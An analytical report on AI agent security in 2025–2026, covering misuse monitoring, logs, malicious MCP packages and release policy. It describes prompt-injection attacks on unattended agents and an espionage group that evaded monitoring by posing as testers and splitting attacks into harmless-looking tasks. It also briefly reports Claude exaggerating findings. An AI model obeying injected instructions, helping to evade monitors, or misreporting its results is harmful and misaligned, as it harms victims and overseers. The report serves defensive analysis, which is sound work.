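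A check on one exchange can catch a request that is harmful by itself, but it can't catch a pattern across several exchanges. Suppose that one account asks for a list of a company's public web servers, another asks for a program that tests whether passwords work, and a third asks for a friendly email to the company's staff. A security consultant might make any of these requests, but someone who saw all three and knew that one person controlled the accounts would be more worried. Stolen credentials can also be hard to detect from one exchange, because a thief's requests may look unusual only in comparison with the owner's normal ones.

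Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument and reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including sophisticated cyberattacks. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that they found the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

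On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. With all of its options turned on, Anthropic's system works as follows:

1. The customer's activity data goes into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials.
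3. If the systems find something, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic needs to read the data.

This removes an obstacle for a bank that is legally restricted in who can see certain documents, because its own investigators already have clearance. The bank can also see who has opened the logs. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

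This arrangement differs from zero retention in the usual sense, however, because the data exists until the window ends. MindStudio, a software company, points out that Anthropic can still read the data, and prefers the term "zero data custody", which is more accurate. An intruder who got into the customer's storage could find conversations that true zero retention would have erased.

The customer also has to respond to the alerts, or as Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". This should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief, but it would work badly if the misuse came from the customer's own management or from the employee who reads the alerts. Anthropic developed the system with large banks and other established companies, where deliberate misuse by management is presumably less likely. Anthropic's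 announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores an alert, or whether the monitoring can link activity across customers' separate stores, which would help catch an attacker using stolen accounts at several companies.

The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. It had just argued that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires stored data, so by its own argument it gave up that detection for these customers in the meantime. Even if Anthropic judged them to be low-risk, their credentials could still be stolen. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased release, with broad availability planned for autumn 2026.

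### The privacy cost of fuller logs

Keeping data away from the AI provider doesn't protect employees from their employer. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow ChatGPT Enterprise administrators to access, share and remove users' content, and make the customer responsible for obtaining any consent needed. People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email to their manager, such as worries about their health or a plan to resign.

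Product features can give a misleading impression of privacy. In October 2026 OpenAI let Enterprise users lock a chat with a four-digit PIN, which keeps it out of their ordinary history and search. The compliance logs still include the chat's messages. OpenAI discloses this in its release notes and documentation, but an employee who sets a PIN may well not have read them.

Agent logs contain more than chat logs because they also record what the agent read, and this makes a complete log worth stealing. If an agent summarises an inbox, the transcript may include emails from people who have never used Claude and were not asked for consent. If it opens a file of passwords, the log may contain the passwords as well as evidence of how they leaked.

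Each copy of these records increases the risk. Anthropic lists more than 50 companies whose products can receive data through its Compliance API. Some of these products only manage accounts and access, while others collect every prompt, response and attachment, including past ones, or are meant to infer what users intend. A customer would normally choose only a few of them, but even one copy may outlast the original, which OpenAI, for example, keeps for 30 days.

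Logs can also protect privacy. Under European law, people can ask a company what personal data it has processed about them. MintMCP argued that companies using Cowork could not answer such requests for data their agents had processed, because the records were scattered across employees' computers. After a leak, a company without logs may have to notify every customer, since it can't tell whose data the agent opened.

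The best compromise is probably to store the basic facts of an action (the user, time, tool and destination) separately from the text of the conversation. Most investigations can start from those facts, and only some need the text. OpenAI partly supports this by letting ordinary administrators grant access to login, audit and app logs, while only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages. It also logs every request to the API, which creates a record of who reads the data. A company could keep the facts for years and the text for a few weeks, and require a second person's approval to open the text. The drawback is that a leak might be noticed only after the text had expired. In the support ticket case, the company could then still establish that the agent had exported the list and emailed it out, but not that a hidden instruction in a ticket was the reason.

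## How far attackers used the gaps

By late 2026, attackers had used coding agents, code sandboxes and MCP servers in attacks on real victims. Most well-documented cases also depended on an older kind of security problem, such as a stolen credential, a lookalike package or an ordinary bug. The strongest evidence that a missing AI control mattered comes from attacks that used prompt injection to steal keys from unattended agents.

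| Kind of case | Case | Interface | What is known about victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with known victims | Espionage group, September 2025 | Claude Code and MCP | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Attack with known victims | Cline, February 2026 | Agent with shell access | Stolen publishing token, about 4,000 downloads of an altered release |
| Attack with known victims | AI vendor's sandbox, disclosed September 2026 | Code sandbox | Stolen API keys |
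| Malicious software in circulation | Fake Postmark server, September 2025 | MCP | 1,643 downloads, no named victim |
| Malicious software in circulation | OpenClaw add-ons, early 2026 | Agent add-ons | At least 824 listings, no victim count |
| Accidental exposure | Asana, May to June 2025 | MCP | About 1,000 customers possibly affected |

The attackers in the espionage case used the AI product themselves, while in the other cases the product's users were victims or could have been. Only the provider's own controls can guard against users who misuse the product, as with the voice scams.

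### Prompt injection against unattended agents

In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant extent. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian-speaking criminal operation, GTG-50020, that had used it successfully. The attackers got malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and obtained the credentials stored there, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers. An API key works like a password, and anyone who has it can use the service at the owner's expense.

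The attackers then used the vendor's keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a later campaign, they tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts worked. The attackers wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

A missing control did matter in this case, because a sandbox protects only what is outside it and this one contained the keys. The vendor could have kept them outside and had separate software add the right key to each approved request. An injected instruction might still have run up a bill, but it could not have revealed the keys. The precaution was known by October 2024, when Anthropic advised developers to limit a computer-use agent's access to sensitive data. The vendor's failure to use an available safeguard explains the theft better than any delay in releasing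 one.

Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection on services built with LiteLLM to extract production keys from cloud containers, but it doesn't give the number of victims.

The case with the most precise dates involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its maintainers used another agent, based on Claude Code, to sort GitHub issues. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, this agent could run shell commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a crafted issue title could inject instructions into the agent. An attacker could then tamper with cached files that a later build job would reuse, and so steal the token Cline used to publish on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

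*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a timeline:

- By 31 January 2026, an account called "glthub-actions", one letter different from the name of GitHub's own automation, had opened and closed several test issues.
- On 9 February, after Cline had ignored his emails, Khan published his findings. The maintainers fixed the flaw about 30 minutes later and deleted the vulnerable workflows.
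- On 17 February, someone used the stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline. It stayed available for about eight hours.

Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, so someone else carried out the real attack. The Hacker News (2026) described the attacker as unknown.

The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the rest of the package was unchanged and that the release delivered no malicious code. Still, OpenClaw can have broad access to a computer, and people who downloaded the release had not asked for it. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

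Either of two controls would probably have stopped the attack. An agent that could only read and label issues could not have tampered with the build, and revoking the token would have prevented the release even after the theft. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the token to the deleted workflow, whose credential nobody had revoked. The attacker probably got the token through prompt injection, but that ordinary lapse left it usable for eight days after Khan's warning.

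### Attackers as customers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, connected through MCP to standard security-testing tools, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

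Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

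The attackers persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security companies who were testing defences. Their software split attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate, such as checking whether a credential worked. This got them past Anthropic's monitoring, which had to connect many such tasks to recognise an attack, until their sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims. It then expanded its classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect attacks earlier.

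MCP's weak authorization did not contribute to this attack. The group ran its own MCP servers, so a login requirement would only have protected the group's tools from outsiders. Faster monitoring would have ended the group's use of Claude sooner and might have saved some victims, but it might not have stopped the campaign. The tools were mostly open source, and a state-backed team could have continued more slowly by hand or with another model.

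A ban may achieve little when attackers use other people's accounts, as the 2026 cases show. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software searched public containers for exposed keys and rotated among them, so the traffic blended with that of the keys' owners. In separate attacks, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks.

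A provider can detect this kind of theft by comparing activity with the owner's usual behaviour, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for retaining business customers' data. A spending limit or expiry date on each key would also have reduced the abuse, even if no one recognised the requests as harmful.

Anthropic concluded that none of the cyber operations in its September report relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers got in through phishing, stolen credentials, exposed services and unpatched equipment, as attackers had for years. AI changed the cost and speed of the attacks. A Russian espionage group, for example, had agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Detection used to force attackers to spend time on new tools, so this automation weakened it as a defence.

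People who misused only the newer interfaces did not appear to present a higher risk than those who misused only chat. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, but risk scores did not differ significantly among accounts limited to chat, to the API or to coding agents.

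This is only weak evidence that the interface doesn't matter. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and the risk score is Anthropic's own. The 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary customers use Claude Code.

Voice fraud should belong in this category too, but there seems to be no well-documented case in which investigators identified a realtime model as the caller. Victims can't tell whether a convincing voice came from a speech-to-speech model, a chain of older models or a person. The 2024 scam experiment with GPT-4o is evidence that such fraud is possible, but it doesn't show whether criminals have committed it.

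### Malicious add-ons

Postmark sends emails such as receipts and password resets for other companies' software. Its owner published an MCP server on GitHub, and somebody copied the code to npm under the name postmark-mcp. On 17 September 2025 the copy's developer released a version with one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. Koi, a security company, noticed the change with its scanning software and published its findings on 25 September.

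Before publishing, Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't reply but deleted the package from npm, which didn't protect people who had already installed it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also lists the version as malicious.

The number of victims is much less certain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It started with 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure was measured. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been of earlier, harmless versions. Download counts also include repeat installations and automated copies.

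ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that is right, users had hardly any time to come to trust the fifteen clean versions, and the case may not fit Koi's warning that a tool can work properly for months, become trusted and then turn malicious.

The safeguards missing from MCP would have done little to prevent this theft. Authorization would not have helped, because users had deliberately given the server access to their email service. A fingerprint of the tool's description would still have matched, since only the code had changed. A confirmation dialog would not have shown the hidden recipient, because the server added it after receiving the agent's request. Even a sandbox with restricted internet access would have had to allow traffic to Postmark,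 which delivered the copies.

Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that users could have avoided the attack by using Postmark's genuine server from GitHub. Postmark had not published its server on npm before the incident, so the obvious name was free for an impostor to take. The same line of code in an ordinary email library would have stolen the same messages without any AI.

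An AI-related name can also make an ordinary attack look like an AI one. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three infected versions of an MCP server from Postman, a developer tools company. The worm that infected them, Shai-Hulud, also spread through npm packages unrelated to MCP. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a fake MCP server for the Postgres database that sends out the computer's name when it is installed. This could be the first step of an attack or someone's test.

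Missing safeguards mattered more for OpenClaw. Users extend this agent with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Most were disguised as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, with instructions for the user to install another program first. That program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

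About two weeks later, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824. The marketplace had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. Other counts were higher. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, with 677 from one of them. Because one person can upload hundreds of near-copies, the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers and an even worse measure of the number of victims.

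At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill on publication and again each day. ClawHub would block skills judged malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones. This check would probably have stopped much of the first campaign if it had existed from the start, because the attackers reused known malware and nearly identical instructions.

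OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning would miss some attacks written in plain language. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the marketplace had failed to block between February and May 2026. One included 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Another contained no conventional malware but instructed the agent to recommend financial products through the publisher's referral links. Two skills from mid-May used the same fake installation step as the first campaign, so the scanners were still failing to detect a method that researchers had described three months earlier.

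A sandbox would have helped in some of these cases. One skill in Koi's audit read the agent's own credentials file and sent it to an outside website. Limits on file and internet access could have prevented this. But if a user follows a skill's instructions and pastes a command into an ordinary terminal, the command runs outside the agent's sandbox. Criminals had used fake installers this way long before OpenClaw.

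### Data exposed by accident

Asana, the project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show one customer's data to another. Asana found the bug 34 days later, on 4 June, and took the server offline. It notified customers on 16 June, according to UpGuard (2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers.

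Asana found no sign that an attacker had used the bug or that customers had viewed each other's data. It still asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This would have been hard for a customer whose agent had mixed material from many tasks into one summary. Customers could request logs from Asana to help with the review.

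Asana's own code had failed to keep customers' data apart, a mistake software companies made long before MCP. MCP's optional authorization was not the cause, because a customer could be properly logged in and still receive another company's data. Testing the new server with two separate customer accounts might well have caught the mistake before release.

It is harder to establish how many OpenClaw users were exposed. In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security entrepreneur Itamar Golan warned that thousands of copies were running on internet servers without authentication. VentureBeat followed his warning with Knostic's count of 1,862 open MCP servers. But Knostic made that count in July 2025, before Clawdbot grew rapidly at the end of that year, so it doesn't support the warning. Many copies of OpenClaw may well have been exposed, but neither figure shows how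 many of them attackers entered.

### Hidden attacks and inflated counts

Several of these attacks were discovered because Koi was already monitoring npm packages and Anthropic was already monitoring its customers' accounts. An injected instruction that makes an office agent email a customer list to a stranger might leave no trace in either place, and perhaps none in the victim company's own logs. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent malicious packages and large campaigns, and underrepresent small thefts through a user's own agent.

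Companies seem to recognise the problem. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders in which only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. It also cites a research note reporting that 68% of organisations can't reliably distinguish an agent's activity from a person's in their logs. The note draws on surveys sponsored by security vendors and describes itself as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

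Published counts can also be too high. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) lists nine "breaches and security failures". One was an attack in the wild (the fake Postmark server) and one was an accidental exposure (Asana). The other seven were flaws or attacks that researchers had found, including the WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations by Invariant Labs. The list is a useful history of MCP's weaknesses, but reading it as a list of victims would overstate their number several times over. Maheshwar wrote it for AuthZed, which sells access-control software.

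Public incident databases have similar problems, though their publishers have no product to sell. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry, classifies flaws in two companies' agent products as an incident, a term OECD reserves for actual harm. The stated reason is that the flaws "were exploited in practice" and data left the system, but both would also be true if a researcher had taken test data from a test account.

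The number of attempted attacks is also a poor measure of the number of victims. Check Point, quoted by Stojan, reported that detections of longer malicious prompt injections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This suggests that attackers were becoming more interested, but a detected prompt may have failed or come from someone testing a defence.

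Providers have the best view of misuse, though each mainly sees misuse of its own models. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Why the rate for software flaws does not carry over

For ordinary software, there is at least an estimate of how often attackers use known flaws. The security company VulnCheck put the share near 1.4% in 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in November. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by the middle of that month, which implies that attackers had exploited roughly 1,400. That rate, about one in 70, can't be assumed to hold for gaps in AI interfaces.

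Nobody has an agreed list of these gaps. A recorded software flaw is usually a specific defect in a named product, with its own identification number. But prompt injection could count as one weakness shared by all language models, one for each product, or one for each tool that returns untrusted text. Under the first definition, attackers have exploited 100% of the list, while under the last, the share could be close to zero.

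Many of the cases here would also not appear in lists of exploited software flaws. The fake Postmark package deceived its users but worked as its developer intended. The espionage group used Claude Code's normal functions. Stolen API keys work because they are valid. The mcp-remote flaw has a CVE number, the usual identifier for a software vulnerability, but most of the missing controls in AI products do not.

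Evidence of exploitation is also harder to collect than it is for conventional software flaws, where defenders can set up decoy machines and look for traffic that matches a known attack. An injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence in an email, worded differently each time, and the resulting action uses the victim's own permissions. A low count of observed attacks could therefore mean that few occurred or that few left evidence.

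VulnCheck's rate counts flaws, so a flaw used against one company has the same weight as one used against thousands. Even if someone could calculate a comparable rate for AI interfaces, it would not show how likely a user is to be attacked.

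## Why companies released first, and what they held back

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 knowing that text on a web page could misdirect the model, and it published its reasons for going ahead anyway. Researchers demonstrated such attacks within days. Reasons like Anthropic's could justify releasing almost any interface before its safeguards.

### Anthropic's argument for early release

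In its post on developing the model, Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. Computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore stayed at AI Safety Level 2, a low tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's potential for catastrophe.
2. Future models may need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make their risks worse.
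3. Releasing the interface early lets Anthropic start working on its safety problems while the stakes are low.
4. It is therefore better to introduce computer use now than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic had some outside support for the low rating. According to its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested the new model before release. But the safety levels measure the potential for catastrophe, and a wiped disk or stolen emails fall far below that. Anthropic acknowledged that its main concerns were present-day harms. Users could not tell from the Level 2 rating how often their agent would follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

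The model's weakness was a better reason to release early. Even with extra steps, Claude completed only 22.0% of OSWorld benchmark tasks, so it would presumably have failed at many tasks an attacker set it. Rehberger's attack showed that this protection was unreliable even then, and it shrinks as models improve.

Early use of Claude taught Anthropic about misuse. When the company tightened its usage rules in August 2025, it cited malicious uses that it had reported in March. There is weaker evidence that early use led to defences against prompt injection. Anthropic's safeguards improved during 2025, but it measured the gains in its own tests, including one with an automated attacker, and such tests don't require a public product. In September 2025, Anthropic was still inviting developers to send feedback on the model's responses, the API and the documentation through a form that didn't mention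 security, though security reports may well have reached the company by other routes.

A closed trial might have taught Anthropic much of what the public beta did. Asana, Canva, DoorDash and three other companies were already using the tool before the beta, some for tasks with hundreds of steps, and Anthropic could have added invited security researchers to that group. But invited testers may miss what an uninvited attacker would try, and Anthropic would have had to guess whom to invite. Learning early is therefore a good reason to let some outsiders use the interface, but a weaker reason to offer it to developers generally.

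Computer use was widely available to developers from the first day of its beta, through Anthropic's own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Enterprise DNA (2026) dates the end of the beta to 19 August 2026, 666 days after launch. By then Anthropic had connected computer use to several generations of stronger models. The launch posts gave a reason to start while models were weak, but no test that the interface had to pass before leaving beta or working with a stronger model.

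The interface was still changing on the day it left beta, so developers who took the end of the beta as a sign that it had settled were getting a partly new product. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* also announced a browser tool that reads the structure of a web page as well as a screenshot. That structure can include text that a person never sees, so the tool could give attackers another place to hide instructions.

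Outsiders bore much of the burden of early release, mostly as risk and as the work of setting up the precautions that Anthropic recommended. The best-known attacks on the beta damaged only the researchers' own test machines, so there is little evidence that this release harmed ordinary users. Other agents have harmed people who had no say in how the agents were used. For example, the people who downloaded the altered version of Cline had not chosen to let an agent with shell access read strangers' GitHub issues.

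### Beta labels, defaults and terms

A beta label warns customers that a product may change or fail, and it can also limit what the company promises. OpenAI called its Atlas browser generally available for consumers but a beta for Business and Enterprise customers. It told those customers that its security and compliance commitments for ChatGPT Enterprise did not cover Atlas. The browser was also outside the scope of OpenAI's independent security certifications.

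The difference in labels makes some sense, because companies need audit records and central controls that a person browsing at home doesn't. But prompt injection threatens both kinds of user. A consumer's browser may be logged in to a bank and a private email account, and an attacker who gains access to those accounts can do damage whatever the product's label.

Atlas's default settings are harder to defend. OpenAI advised companies to start with a small pilot group and data that wasn't sensitive, but Atlas was on by default for Business customers, so they had it before anyone could choose a pilot group. It was off by default for Enterprise customers, who are usually larger and more likely to have security staff, so the cautious default went to the customers best able to manage without it.

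OpenAI may have treated Enterprise customers differently because they tend to negotiate stricter contracts. It may also have expected small companies to want new features without any setup. But it could still have left the agent off for Business customers and let them turn it on.

Open standards that make security optional, as MCP does with authorization, shift responsibility in a similar way. Terms of service can go further. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, reports that OpenAI's terms of 30 September 2026 require people who deploy its autonomous agents to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor the agents. The terms also make these people liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf.

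Holding the user liable is reasonable when the user asks an agent to buy the wrong ticket. It is less reasonable when a hidden instruction on a shopping site causes the purchase, because the user can't see the instruction or retrain the model. The provider knows much more about how often such attacks succeed against its model. If users were liable for all of these purchases, the provider would have less financial incentive to prevent them.

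### What a company can finish before launch

The best reply to this criticism is that nobody can finish the controls for an interface that doesn't exist yet. A classifier needs examples of real use, and attackers adapt to whatever the company releases. Developers also know their own applications better than the provider does. The same function call might look up the weather in one application and a patient's diagnosis in another, and the provider often can't tell which.

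This reply is largely right for classifiers but much less convincing for off switches, logs and sandboxes, which don't need such examples. OpenAI released Code Interpreter with a sandbox and Library with exports.

Releasing logging late also leaves permanent gaps in the record. For this reason, Anthropic's course for administrators advises turning on the Compliance API before staff get access to Claude. Some records, including transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' computers, exist only for periods when the API was on. Customers who adopted Claude Code in its first 18 months couldn't follow this advice, because the API didn't yet cover Claude Code.

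Knowing their own risks helps developers only if the provider gives them a way to act on that knowledge. A hospital may know exactly which records an agent must not open, but if the only control turns the whole agent off, the hospital must either give up the product or accept the risk.

### Usage policies for agents

Usage policies applied to agents before mentioning them in any detail. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June of that year, covered everyone who used the company's products, so anyone who committed fraud with the computer use feature in October 2024 was already breaking the rules.

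Anthropic published more specific rules on 15 August 2025, 297 days after the computer-use beta began. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) named Claude Code and computer use among the reasons for a new section banning malicious attacks on computers and networks. Anthropic still allowed security work such as looking for flaws with the system owner's consent. The changes took effect on 15 September, the same month as the Chinese espionage group's campaign with Claude Code. The policy gave Anthropic clear grounds for banning the group's accounts, but it couldn't stop people willing to lie about being security testers.

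Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also gives examples of prohibited uses, such as building copies of legitimate websites, flooding emergency lines, running click farms and entering another person's account with stored credentials. Nearly all of the examples concern a customer with bad intentions. They don't cover an honest customer whose agent follows hidden instructions from a stranger, who may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

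OpenAI had a comparable page, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), dated 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. The page also applied to Operator, so an earlier version may have existed. Besides fraud and harassment, OpenAI prohibited some uses that an honest customer might want, including automated stock trading and decisions about credit or employment made without a person involved. These rules limit harm from an agent's mistakes as well as from deliberate misuse.

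Later changes have dealt more with who gets access. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for intermediaries that resell or pass on access to its models, and clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. The summary of changes doesn't mention agents, but approving intermediaries could help OpenAI trace misuse by agents, because an intermediary can hide which customer is behind a request.

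### When administrators could restrict tools

Administrator settings can prevent behavior that a usage policy only prohibits. At first, ChatGPT workspace administrators had to either allow or block all the actions that custom GPTs built in their workspace could use to contact outside services. In July 2024, about eight months after custom GPTs launched, OpenAI let administrators approve specific domains instead. A company could then allow its travel-booking service, for example, and block every other site.

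| Date | Control | Interface | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2024 | Approved domains for GPT actions | Custom GPTs, November 2023 | About 8 months |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's usage guidance for ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 0 days |
| 15 August 2025 | Anthropic's usage guidance for agents | Computer use, October 2024 | 297 days |
| 22 May 2026 | Limits on the actions of workspace agents | Workspace agents, general availability in May 2026 | 0 days from general availability |

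Anthropic's release notes list administrator controls for Claude Desktop on 21 August 2025, almost nine months after the app could first connect to local MCP servers. For Claude Code, companies can use managed settings, which are rules stored on each employee's machine. According to The Hacker News, these rules override user and project settings. This matters because a stranger may have written a downloaded project's settings.

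The workspace agents that OpenAI made generally available in May 2026 can carry out whole workflows across several apps. OpenAI let the person building an agent limit its actions in each app, so that it could, for example, read a customer database but not change it. Administrators could also view agents' activity. But an employee building an agent in a hurry may grant it every action to avoid errors.

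Companies can now also use Anthropic's inference hooks to run their own check on prompts to Claude. Every prompt from chat, Cowork and Claude Code first goes to a server run by the company or its security supplier, which allows or denies it. Anthropic presents this as a way to keep certain content from reaching Claude. Judging an agent's next action is a different task, because a harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful action once the agent has read something malicious.

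### Whether tests of models also gate interfaces

Before releasing a powerful model, the large AI companies test it for dangerous abilities. On paper, OpenAI's rules for these tests also cover interfaces. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to assess agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and to reassess an existing model if "significant new features" make the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI has published assessment results for Operator and its research agent as well as for new models.

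The framework gives a reason for a new interface to trigger a new review. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe by showing that it lacks the channels through which it could cause harm. For example, a model that can only write text can't empty a bank account. If OpenAI then gives it a browser, that argument no longer holds, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

But the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An agent that leaks one company's customer list does far less damage, and even an attack on thousands of small companies might not qualify. OpenAI tested Operator and ChatGPT agent for prompt injection and published the results, but the framework set no failure rate that would have blocked either release.

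Persuasion is another gap. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that these risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies, such as usage policies. A voice model that became much better at winning a caller's trust would therefore not cross a framework threshold for that reason alone.

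Recent laws also focus on models. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own separate framework. It relies on legal thresholds for computing power. Adding a browser to an existing model requires little or no new training, so a threshold based on training would not by itself detect the change.

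The more practical government advice is about how to build systems. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended that developers limit an agent's powers when it reads text from strangers. That advice applies to any interface, whatever the size of the model, but developers can choose whether to follow it.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported new tests of whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within the scope its user authorised. Unlike tests of chemistry knowledge, these measure how a model behaves when it has tools. A good result would still not show that a particular app asks for confirmation at the right time or logs what the model does.

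### Limited releases and withheld models

Companies have also limited early access to some products. OpenAI first released Operator only to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. Anthropic started its Chrome extension with 1,000 users, widened access in stages and ended the pilot about a year later, as Claude Marketplaces' *Claude in Chrome opens to everyone* (2026) reports. Each preview limited how many people a mistake could harm and gave the company time to test better safeguards. The extension's slower rollout also suggests that Anthropic could have released computer use to fewer people at first.

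The largest public case of restraint was OpenAI's slowing of its upcoming Astra model over concerns about its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. In cybersecurity, this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

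OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

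This shows that a company can switch off an interface for its existing models until the controls are ready. The controls were familiar, including stronger sandboxes, fewer standing permissions and better isolation from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools, so its own researchers had been working with the same kind of gap as its customers.

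OpenAI reported that the new safeguards were very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A company that uses such safeguards while its rivals don't will develop models more slowly, at least in the short term.

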